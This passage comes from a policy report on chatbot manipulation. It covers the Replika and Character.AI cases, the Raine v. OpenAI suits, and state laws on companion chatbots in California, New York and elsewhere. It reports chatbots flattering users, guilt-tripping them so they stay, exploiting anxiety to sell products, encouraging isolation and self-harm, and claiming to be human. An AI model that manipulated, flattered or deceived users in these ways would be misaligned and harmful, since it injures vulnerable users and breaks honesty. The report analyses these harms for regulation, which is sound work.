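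Developers can largely rewrite their rules at will. Google, for example, can change its thresholds and tests after an internal review. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, considers the new version an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. It also notes that this was the first version Google published without a press release.

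Competition can weaken such rules even if nobody rewrites them. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether a rival's public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company and one model, but if every developer used it, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

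The code limits this freedom somewhat, and a signatory cannot simply drop manipulation from its assessments. It must review its framework at least once a year, record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming an update. The AI Office does not have to approve changes, but it can question them and, since August 2026, order the company to reduce a risk. Users and journalists may see only a summary.

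Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) argue in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* that such rules neglect the market incentives that shape how models communicate. They call for more attention to competition and to how companies design the technology, alongside the existing rules. Their subject is political and social bias, but the point also applies to flattery. A developer that loses customers when its assistant becomes less agreeable has a reason to relax its own rule against sycophancy, and the code sets no minimum standard for that rule.

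## Lawsuits and regulators' cases against chatbot companies, 2023 to 2026

Regulators and bereaved families used older laws against chatbot companies while legislators and developers were writing new rules. Data protection law produced the earliest results. Most of the lawsuits rely on product liability law, which makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. Many of these cases are at an early stage, and the best-known one ended in a settlement.

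### Complaints about Replika

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companion app Replika to suspend its service in the country because of risks to children, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In 2025, the Garante fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million.

datepersonale.md, a Moldovan data protection site, summarises the grounds. Until the day of the suspension, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing what users told the chatbot. Its privacy policy was deficient. It claimed to exclude minors but did nothing to check users' ages, and the checks it added later still had flaws. The European Data Protection Board's notice of the fine adds that the Garante may separately investigate the legal basis for processing data throughout the life of Replika's underlying AI system, which would include its training.

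None of these grounds concerns emotional pressure. Luka could have fixed its paperwork and its age checks and left every guilt trip in place.

Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) attributes this to regulatory pressure. Such changes can distress users who are attached to their chatbot, so regulators could at least require companies to prepare users for them.

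In January 2025, three organisations complained about Replika to the FTC in the United States. According to Mills, their 67-page complaint alleged that Luka, Replika's developer, had faked testimonials, exploited users' vulnerabilities through the app's design and used manipulative tactics to sell paid features. A complaint does not oblige the FTC to bring a case.

The FTC opened a broader inquiry in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they earn money from engagement, how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they protect children. The FTC can demand such information without suspecting a company of breaking the law. The answers could show whether a company knew that its chatbot made people dependent. To stop a practice or get compensation for users, the FTC would have to bring a separate case and prove deception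 or unfairness.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company had recklessly released a dangerous product to the public, including teenagers. She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

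In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. Futurism quotes her finding that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether chatbot output could be speech, and accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

The argument that users have a right to read a chatbot's replies seems stronger than the argument that those replies are the company's own speech, since nobody at the company decides to send a particular reply. People have good reason to object if a court limits what they may read, whoever or whatever wrote it. That objection is weakest when a user says they want to leave and the chatbot presses them to stay.

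Conway also allowed Garcia's product liability claims. Strict liability applies only to products, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically viewed software as a service. According to a George Mason University paper (2026), the ruling means that Character.AI may count as a product. Conway limited the claims to defects in the app, excluding the ideas and expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly such a defect. A chatbot's guilt trip is harder to classify, because it consists of words but may also result from how the company trained the model.

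Conway dismissed a claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three more suits in September 2025. In January 2026, the companies settled five suits by families, including Garcia's. Conway is a trial judge and no appeals court had reviewed her rulings, so other courts need not follow them.

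### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve and wrote that its priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

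OpenAI denied responsibility in court that November. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The Superior Court of California (2026) then considered whether to coordinate Raine and similar cases so that one judge could manage their shared questions. By July 2026 that judge had about two dozen suits and was just beginning to plan the litigation, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The plaintiffs'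 lawyers expected at least 50 suits in total.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026, according to Courthouse News, the judge rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss the case or pause it while a similar one proceeds in state court, and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

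The free speech question also remains open. A widow is suing OpenAI in Florida over a mass shooting that she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has asked the court to reject the company's First Amendment defence.

### Duty, defect, causation and damage

Most of these families rely on the idea that the chatbot's design was defective. They have to establish four things.

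Plaintiffs must show that the company owed them a duty. A manufacturer must generally make its product reasonably safe for the people it can expect to use it. Plaintiffs claiming negligence must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability they need only show that it sold a defective product. The duty is clearer towards users than towards people who don't use the product. In the Florida shooting case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

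A plaintiff in California can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The second approach usually involves comparing the design with a safer one. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes courts that look at individual features, such as warnings, default settings and safeguards, instead of asking whether software in general is a product.

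The Raines allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt conversations, but weaker evidence that blocking would have been safer, because a chatbot that abruptly stops responding could leave a suicidal person more isolated. A jury would have to compare ChatGPT with a realistic alternative, such as a chatbot that stopped encouraging the user and helped them reach someone.

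Causation will probably be the hardest part to prove. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from other people, that this made him psychologically dependent on it, that the dependence led to severe depression, and that he died by suicide after a conversation of about four hours. Each step needs evidence. A company can argue that the illness came before the heavy use. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can prevent anyone else from being held legally responsible for it, although there are exceptions.

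Lawyers are choosing cases with the difficulty of proving causation in mind. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. The organisation stresses that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. That would help to rule out other explanations, but it would not by itself prove that ChatGPT caused his death. The conversation logs should help both sides, since they record what the chatbot wrote and when the user's mood changed.

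Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered damage that the law recognises. A death qualifies, but for people who survive, much depends on how serious the harm was and whether a doctor can identify it.

A lawsuit can reveal evidence because the company may have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments before trial. Chambers points out that this can happen even if the company later wins on the law. A settlement usually keeps much of this material private, so the public may learn little from the cases that companies most want to end.

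### What the states are suing over

State attorneys general can sue without a bereaved family as plaintiff. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation and changes to the company's conduct, according to PPC Land (2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to Florida state court (Dickerson, 2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it falsely presented its products as safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence. They mention harm to critical thinking, which the laws discussed so far hardly address.

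OpenAI said GPT-4o flattered users because the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which conflicts with the allegation that it meant to manipulate people. But a false claim about safety can be deceptive whatever the company intended. Cases based on such claims have a weakness, because a developer could reduce the risk of being sued by making fewer safety claims without changing the chatbot.

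### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits were evidently expensive enough to matter, but they may not have been decisive, because the company also had trouble paying for the technology.

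Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company. Character Technologies also wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, people who say the app harmed them will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors, rather than from the new owner.

On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its app with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the app running and receive users' chat histories, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

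Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. The standard contract that the company offered to bidders in November included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The court could still add protections when it approves the sale. Character Technologies insists that it is not selling data to a data buyer and that Smirks and Pangs will maintain its privacy standards, but another company will soon hold conversations in which adults confided in the chatbot.

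### A user who was manipulated but not gravely injured

Product liability offers little to the user in Case 1, whose companion chatbot acts hurt whenever they leave. A safer design exists, since De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative goodbyes in one of the apps they tested. But the user has lost sleep and has no diagnosis, so damages would be small and few lawyers would take the case. Tech Observer describes a suit by Paul Hebert, who survived and is claiming for psychological harm from ChatGPT. Two plaintiffs represented by Tech Justice Law say that months of manipulation left them with psychosis. Wins for all three would not necessarily help the user in Case 1, whose lost sleep is a far less serious injury.

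In Case 2, an assistant exploited a user's anxiety to sell them a costly health product. That user has at least lost money, but product liability does not usually cover a bad purchase, so a consumer protection claim would be more promising. Users with similar losses could also sue together, as in a proposed class action of October 2026 that accuses OpenAI of improperly collecting children's data. Manipulation is harder to litigate as a class action, however, because the assistant may have said something different to every customer.

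The user in Case 3, who lets a flattering assistant make their decisions, is satisfied and so has no reason to sue. A state could act on their behalf, and the eight states' concern about critical thinking fits this case well. A court might order the company to change its product or its advertising, but the user would probably receive nothing.

A parent can sue on behalf of a 15-year-old user and can also argue that the company's age checks were weak. The teenager would still need to have suffered harm that a court can compensate.

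European users will soon have stronger product liability protection. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) predicts that the EU's revised directive on defective products will encourage such claims. The directive expressly covers software and is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers psychological harm only if the harm is medically recognised, so it could help someone with depression but not the user in Case 1.

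### From lawsuits to legislation

The lawsuits have had more influence on legislators than on the law that judges apply. Maria Raine publicly urged New York to regulate chatbots, and lawmakers and advocates credit testimony like hers with helping to pass a bill in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Albany Moves To Pull Plug On Risky AI Chatbots For Kids* (2026). If a company knows a user is a minor, the bill would stop it from offering that user a chatbot that claims to have human emotions or encourages secrecy. A parent or an official could then object to the feature itself, without proving that it caused a death.

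Companies have also changed their products, though not always thoroughly. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, after Garcia and other parents sued. A year later, in *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked some of Character.AI's characters whether they were human. One that claimed to be a time traveller and another playing Oscar Wilde both said yes.

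## American state laws on companion chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, American states have passed laws that set rules for chatbot companies in advance, whereas lawsuits mostly help people who have already suffered a grave injury. The earliest laws mainly require chatbots to disclose that they are software and to refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. In autumn 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws that deal directly with flattery, simulated emotion and the use of what users have confided. Both laws are meant for users under 18.

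### New York's first law

New York's first chatbot law, passed as part of the state budget, took effect on 5 November 2025. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* sets out the main duties. Companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service. They must also regularly remind users that they are talking to software, at least every three hours in a long conversation. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

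The law covers "AI companions", which simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users but never asks how they feel might fall outside this definition.

WSHU (2025) reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul was concerned about chatbots that store people's preferences and keep them engaged. But the state's law does not prohibit tactics for keeping people engaged. According to Pluribus News, legislators took the text from broader bills and left out two other proposals: parental permission for minors and liability for chatbots that promote self-harm.

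### California's SB 243

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes this definition as slightly broader than New York's, because California's does not mention memory or unsolicited prompts.

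The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. A general-purpose assistant should not qualify for this exclusion, even if its company calls it a productivity tool, because people also confide in assistants. The definition also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

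*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature, treats it as less certain that the law covers mainstream products. It also notes that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators made changes that industry had requested, including the exemptions for speakers and games.

Companies must disclose to all users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

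SB 243 lets injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. They can sue only over a breach of the law's own duties, none of which concerns manipulation. A user whose chatbot makes them feel guilty every night has no claim under SB 243 if the company has made its disclosures and maintains its crisis protocol.

In 2025, California's legislature also passed a much stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California State Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025) would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill could amount to a total ban on companion chatbots for minors.

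### How the laws of twelve states differ

By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

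The laws differ most in which products they cover. Most apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain relationships, but the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. The broader wording clearly covers assistants such as Claude and Gemini unless an exemption applies.

Ten of the twelve laws (all but New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's) add protections for minors. They generally require companies to take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependence and engagement rewards, such as points for continuing to chat. A company that makes a serious effort can comply even if its chatbot occasionally manipulates a child. Most of these duties apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

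Oregon's law is unusually specific about emotional pressure. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making statements to minors that would lead a reasonable person to think it was human, including statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user." This example suggests that the law applies even when a teenager knows they are talking to software, since including it would otherwise make little sense. A company could still argue that such a teenager is not misled.

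Washington, Connecticut and Colorado take different approaches, and Washington's does the most for adults because companies there must prevent chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human. Several other states have this rule only for minors. The rule covers only deception, so a chatbot could admit to being software and then plead with the user to stay.

Connecticut bans companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The ban resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed, and Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is broader than those in other states. The word "capable" makes the ban very strict, because almost any language model without safeguards can produce emotional blackmail. A company would have to show that its safeguards make such output too unlikely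 to be reasonably foreseeable.

Colorado requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, so they can't avoid their duties to minors by not asking. The state's attorney general published proposed rules on 11 August 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says they suggest that largely the same methods of estimating age will satisfy both Colorado and California. Colorado also restricts chatbots from posing as licensed professionals such as dietitians and lawyers, whose advice people might follow without question.

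### California's second law

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Its full text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains the most detailed American rules so far on how a chatbot may treat a child.

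By default, a chatbot may not carry what a child wrote in one conversation into later ones, although the rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Push notifications are off, and a child can chat for at most an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that they need to return often
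- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess and reduce its risks to children. Large companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, so many companion apps will not need one for years.

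Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue over violations of most of the safeguards, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

Earlier versions were stronger in some respects. According to the official summaries published by CalMatters (2026), legislators removed punitive damages, an annual public report on the audits, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. Under the final law, the attorney general automatically receives only a summary of each audit and needs a reason to request the full report.

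SB 1119 removes SB 243's special duties to minors on 1 January 2027, but its own safeguards for children do not apply until 1 July. During those six months, California law appears not to require chatbots to suggest breaks to children.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Hochul signed New York's second chatbot law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the state Assembly passed it unanimously in June. The enacted text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers generative AI systems, including general-purpose assistants, that people talk to in ordinary language and that give "ongoing, adaptive responses". Exemptions for customer service, research and technical help apply only if the chatbot cannot discuss anything else.

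The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". Eight of them concern how a chatbot relates to a minor:

- suggesting that it is human or alive, or that it experiences human emotions
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting anything as its personal opinion, or making an emotional appeal
- engaging in flattery or sycophancy
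- raising the user's emotions without being asked
- using information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
- deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings
- simulating companionship, or deceiving minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation

The other four are promoting self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; increasing engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails; and sexual content.

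The attorney general does not have to prove that a company intended to manipulate anyone, that a child made a different decision, or that the child suffered harm. All three questions can be difficult under the EU's ban on manipulative AI. New York's test for deception also expressly protects "credulous and unthinking minors", whereas European consumer law usually starts from the average consumer.

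The first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" and let injured people sue. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves and they did, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Legislators removed all of these provisions. The first version was looser on flattery, which it restricted only when a chatbot prioritised it over the user's safety, whereas the enacted law bans flattery of minors altogether.

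A company may offer the restricted features only to users who are not known to be minors and whom it has verified as adults by a permitted method, so adults who have not proved their age get the same protection as children. Companies can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either does not require government identification or keeps the user anonymous. They must generally delete the information used to check age afterwards.

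Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages, give up its profits, or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

| | New York, 2025 | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027, with most duties from July | January 2027 |
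| Products | Chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Same as SB 243 | Nearly all generative chatbots |
| Who gets the main protections | All users | All users, with extra duties to known minors until 2027 | Children, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | Minors, and adults who have not proved their age |
| Flattery | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Banned |
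| Simulated emotion | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures against claims to feel emotion | Banned |
| Information from earlier conversations | No rule | No rule | Mostly off by default | No use of personal matters |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Public prosecutors and harmed children | Attorney general |

### The three test cases under state law

In Case 1, a companion chatbot tells its user every night that it will be hurt if they leave. The state laws do almost nothing to prevent this if the user is an adult. The user already knows that the chatbot is software, and a crisis protocol doesn't apply to someone who is losing sleep but is not suicidal. New York's reminder every three hours might prompt them to stop, but a 40-minute conversation at bedtime would end before the second reminder.

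Case 1 is one of the easiest cases if the user is 15. In New York, a chatbot's claim to be hurt counts as both a suggestion that it has human emotions and an emotional appeal, and the company would be liable even if the model had learned the behaviour in training. In California, the company would have to show that it took reasonable measures to prevent the replies, because they discourage breaks and claim a capacity for emotion. The two-hour daily limit would also help, and an inspector could check it without interpreting the replies, although the user could still spend those two hours on the chatbot after midnight.

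There is another gap for adults in Case 2, in which an assistant uses someone's anxiety to sell them a costly health product. The new California and New York laws address advertising and the use of what people confide in a chatbot only for the users they protect as children. An adult would have to rely on consumer and privacy laws.

California forbids a chatbot company from using personal information in a 15-year-old's chat to target advertising at them. The company can still advertise based on the teenager's "expressed interest in goods or services". It might claim that a teenager who asked for something to calm their nerves had expressed such an interest, though using the anxiety itself to target the advertising would be hard to defend. A teenager who spent $200 on the product could not sue under SB 1119 for that loss alone, but a prosecutor could act.

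New York's rule on confidences is easier to avoid in Case 2, because it allows an assistant to use what the teenager wrote earlier in the same session and within the past 12 hours. An assistant could therefore recommend the product ten minutes after the teenager mentions the anxiety. But it would break other parts of the law if it brought up the teenager's feelings without being asked, or implied that it was recommending the product as a friend.

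State chatbot laws give essentially no protection to an adult in Case 3, whose assistant flatters them while they hand over decisions about work, money and family. New York, however, bans an assistant from flattering a 15-year-old or presenting replies as its own opinions. The assistant could still list the arguments for and against changing schools, but it could not write that it thought the teenager should move.

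California's rule against excessive flattery would cover the most obvious praise in Case 3. It might not cover mild agreement that is harmless in any single reply but persuasive over several months. Turning off memory should reduce this effect, since user profiles increased sycophancy in many of the models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. SB 1119 also addresses reliance on a chatbot for emotional support, but not for decisions.

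Adults can get some of these protections indirectly. New York's law protects adults who have not proved their age, and a California company can choose to treat every user as a child. But a lonely adult who wants an affectionate companion will probably verify their age and lose the protection they may need.

### Virginia's argument for covering all chatbots

Most early state laws apply to companion chatbots. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science concluded in August 2026 that the distinction between companion chatbots and other chatbots that people use for companionship is not meaningful for policy. The commission attributes the emotional risks to the language models and to design features that both kinds share, such as sycophancy and replies that make it hard to leave the conversation.

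A law limited to products marketed as companions would miss most conversations in which people seek emotional support from AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who sought such support used a product marketed for companionship. In an American survey that JCOTS cites, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI.

Distinguishing companion chatbots from general-purpose assistants still has some value. JCOTS also cites tests in which researchers simulated teenagers in a health crisis. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. So a regulator with few staff might sensibly inspect companion chatbots first, even if the law covers assistants too.

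Virginia's legislature considered two chatbot bills in 2026 and referred them to the commission for study. One of them, SB 796, would have required large chatbot companies to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent, and to reduce the risk. It would also have let injured people sue. The bill comes closer to protecting adults from dependence than any of the enacted laws described above, although companies would need to monitor private conversations closely to comply.

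JCOTS recommends that companies be required to let all users leave a conversation without manipulative obstacles, which would cover Case 1. The default version of a chatbot would also have limited sycophancy and would not act like a person, which would help in Case 3. Adults could still choose a more intimate version after creating an account. This seems to respect adults' autonomy better than making their protection depend on proof of age. However, the recommendations do not specify how much sycophancy is acceptable.

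### Free speech and vague rules

Opponents of New York's new law argue that it violates the First Amendment. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, objects to the law's vague language on these grounds. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech.

A ban on opinions and flattery restricts what a chatbot can write based on its content, and American courts are usually suspicious of such rules. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. The chatbot ban could face the same problem, since JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence of a general causal link between particular chatbot features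 and emotional harm.

States can reply that they are regulating product design. That argument is quite persuasive for time limits, notifications and memory settings, which apply regardless of what the chatbot writes. It is weaker for New York's ban on personal opinions, which would cover a chatbot telling a teenager which of two novels it prefers. Courts therefore seem more likely to uphold California's law, at least in part.

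Vagueness is a problem even if the First Amendment does not apply. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The sentence could be read as encouragement or as illegal flattery. New York's law also applies to features that produce a banned reply "at any point" in an interaction, so a company might be liable for one unexpected sentence.

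The attorney general could solve part of this problem by publishing examples and concentrating on repeated behaviour. New York could also copy California's "reasonable measures" standard for the categories that are hardest to define, such as flattery. That would give companies more certainty but also let them defend a manipulative chatbot by showing that they had made a reasonable effort to fix it.

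### Age checks, costs and the loss of useful support

Age checks can require adults to give up some privacy before they can use a chatbot freely. JCOTS warns that the checks may also lead companies to collect more data about minors, and that users can get around many of the checks. New York's deletion rule and its alternatives to government identification reduce these privacy risks. In California, the user's device or app store will often pass on an age bracket, so the chatbot company needn't see any documents, but this does not work for many people who use a chatbot in a web browser. Eichen and Leong write that the state's proposed rules for those cases permit facial analysis, identity documents, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

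Companies also object to following different rules in different states. California requires companies to take reasonable measures, while New York bans particular chatbot features, so a process that satisfies California may not be enough in New York. The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the New York bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that the state should first see how its 2025 law worked. This argument is less convincing because the 2025 law contains no rule on manipulation to test.

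Small companies have a better case, because they must pay for legal advice and testing from much lower revenue. In the California State Assembly's *AB 2023*, an analysis of a similar bill, American Innovators Network complains that the costs fall disproportionately on startups. The Children's Advocacy Institute criticised the same bill for not protecting children enough. California's temporary exemption from audits is a reasonable compromise on cost, but a small companion app can harm its users as badly as a large one.

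Strict rules could also deprive teenagers of useful help. In one survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions had used social skills practised in those conversations in real life. Tech:NYC fears that companies will restrict tutoring and homework tools. California's law makes this more likely, because a company that excludes children avoids nearly all the new duties. But there is little evidence that the benefits last. In a study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, the improvement in symptoms was clear after two months but negligible after three.

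New York's memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. In a Future of Privacy Forum example that also appears in Brinsa, a child mentions a peanut allergy to a chatbot and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts. The law might forbid the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child. California's memory rule avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety. New York could add the same exemption without letting companies use a child's confidences to keep the child talking.

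### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. According to JCOTS, the House of Representatives had passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. California adopted roughly this level of protection in 2025.

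The other bills were at an earlier stage. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and require age verification. The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures, break reminders and crisis policies for minors, as well as a four-year government study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also block states from passing laws on the same matters. Companies would probably argue that this overrode much of California's and New York's laws, so a fairly weak federal law could leave children less protected than they are now.

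President Donald Trump has also tried to discourage state regulation. His December 2025 executive order opposed state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, but exempted child safety. The order does not cancel any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that states have continued to legislate despite Trump's warnings.

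JCOTS found that several states had concentrated on minors because of the exemption for child safety, which helps explain why these laws do so little for adults. A state that banned manipulative goodbyes for everyone would protect the adult in Case 1 but would also give the federal government more reason to challenge the law.

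## Rules on human-like chatbots in China, the United Kingdom and Australia, 2025 to 2026

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services restrict flattery, emotional dependence and psychological manipulation nationwide, whatever the user's age. American state laws, by contrast, do little for adults who become dependent on a chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July.

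China already limited how long children could play video games. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe China's chatbot measures as the first to apply this anti-addiction approach to AI systems. They add that Chinese policy discussions frequently cite the Florida lawsuit against Character.AI.

### Which chatbots the Chinese measures cover

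City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated all 32 articles of the final text in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暂定弁法* (2026). The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and educational services are exempt only if they do not involve such interaction. A general-purpose assistant could therefore be covered if people keep confiding in it.

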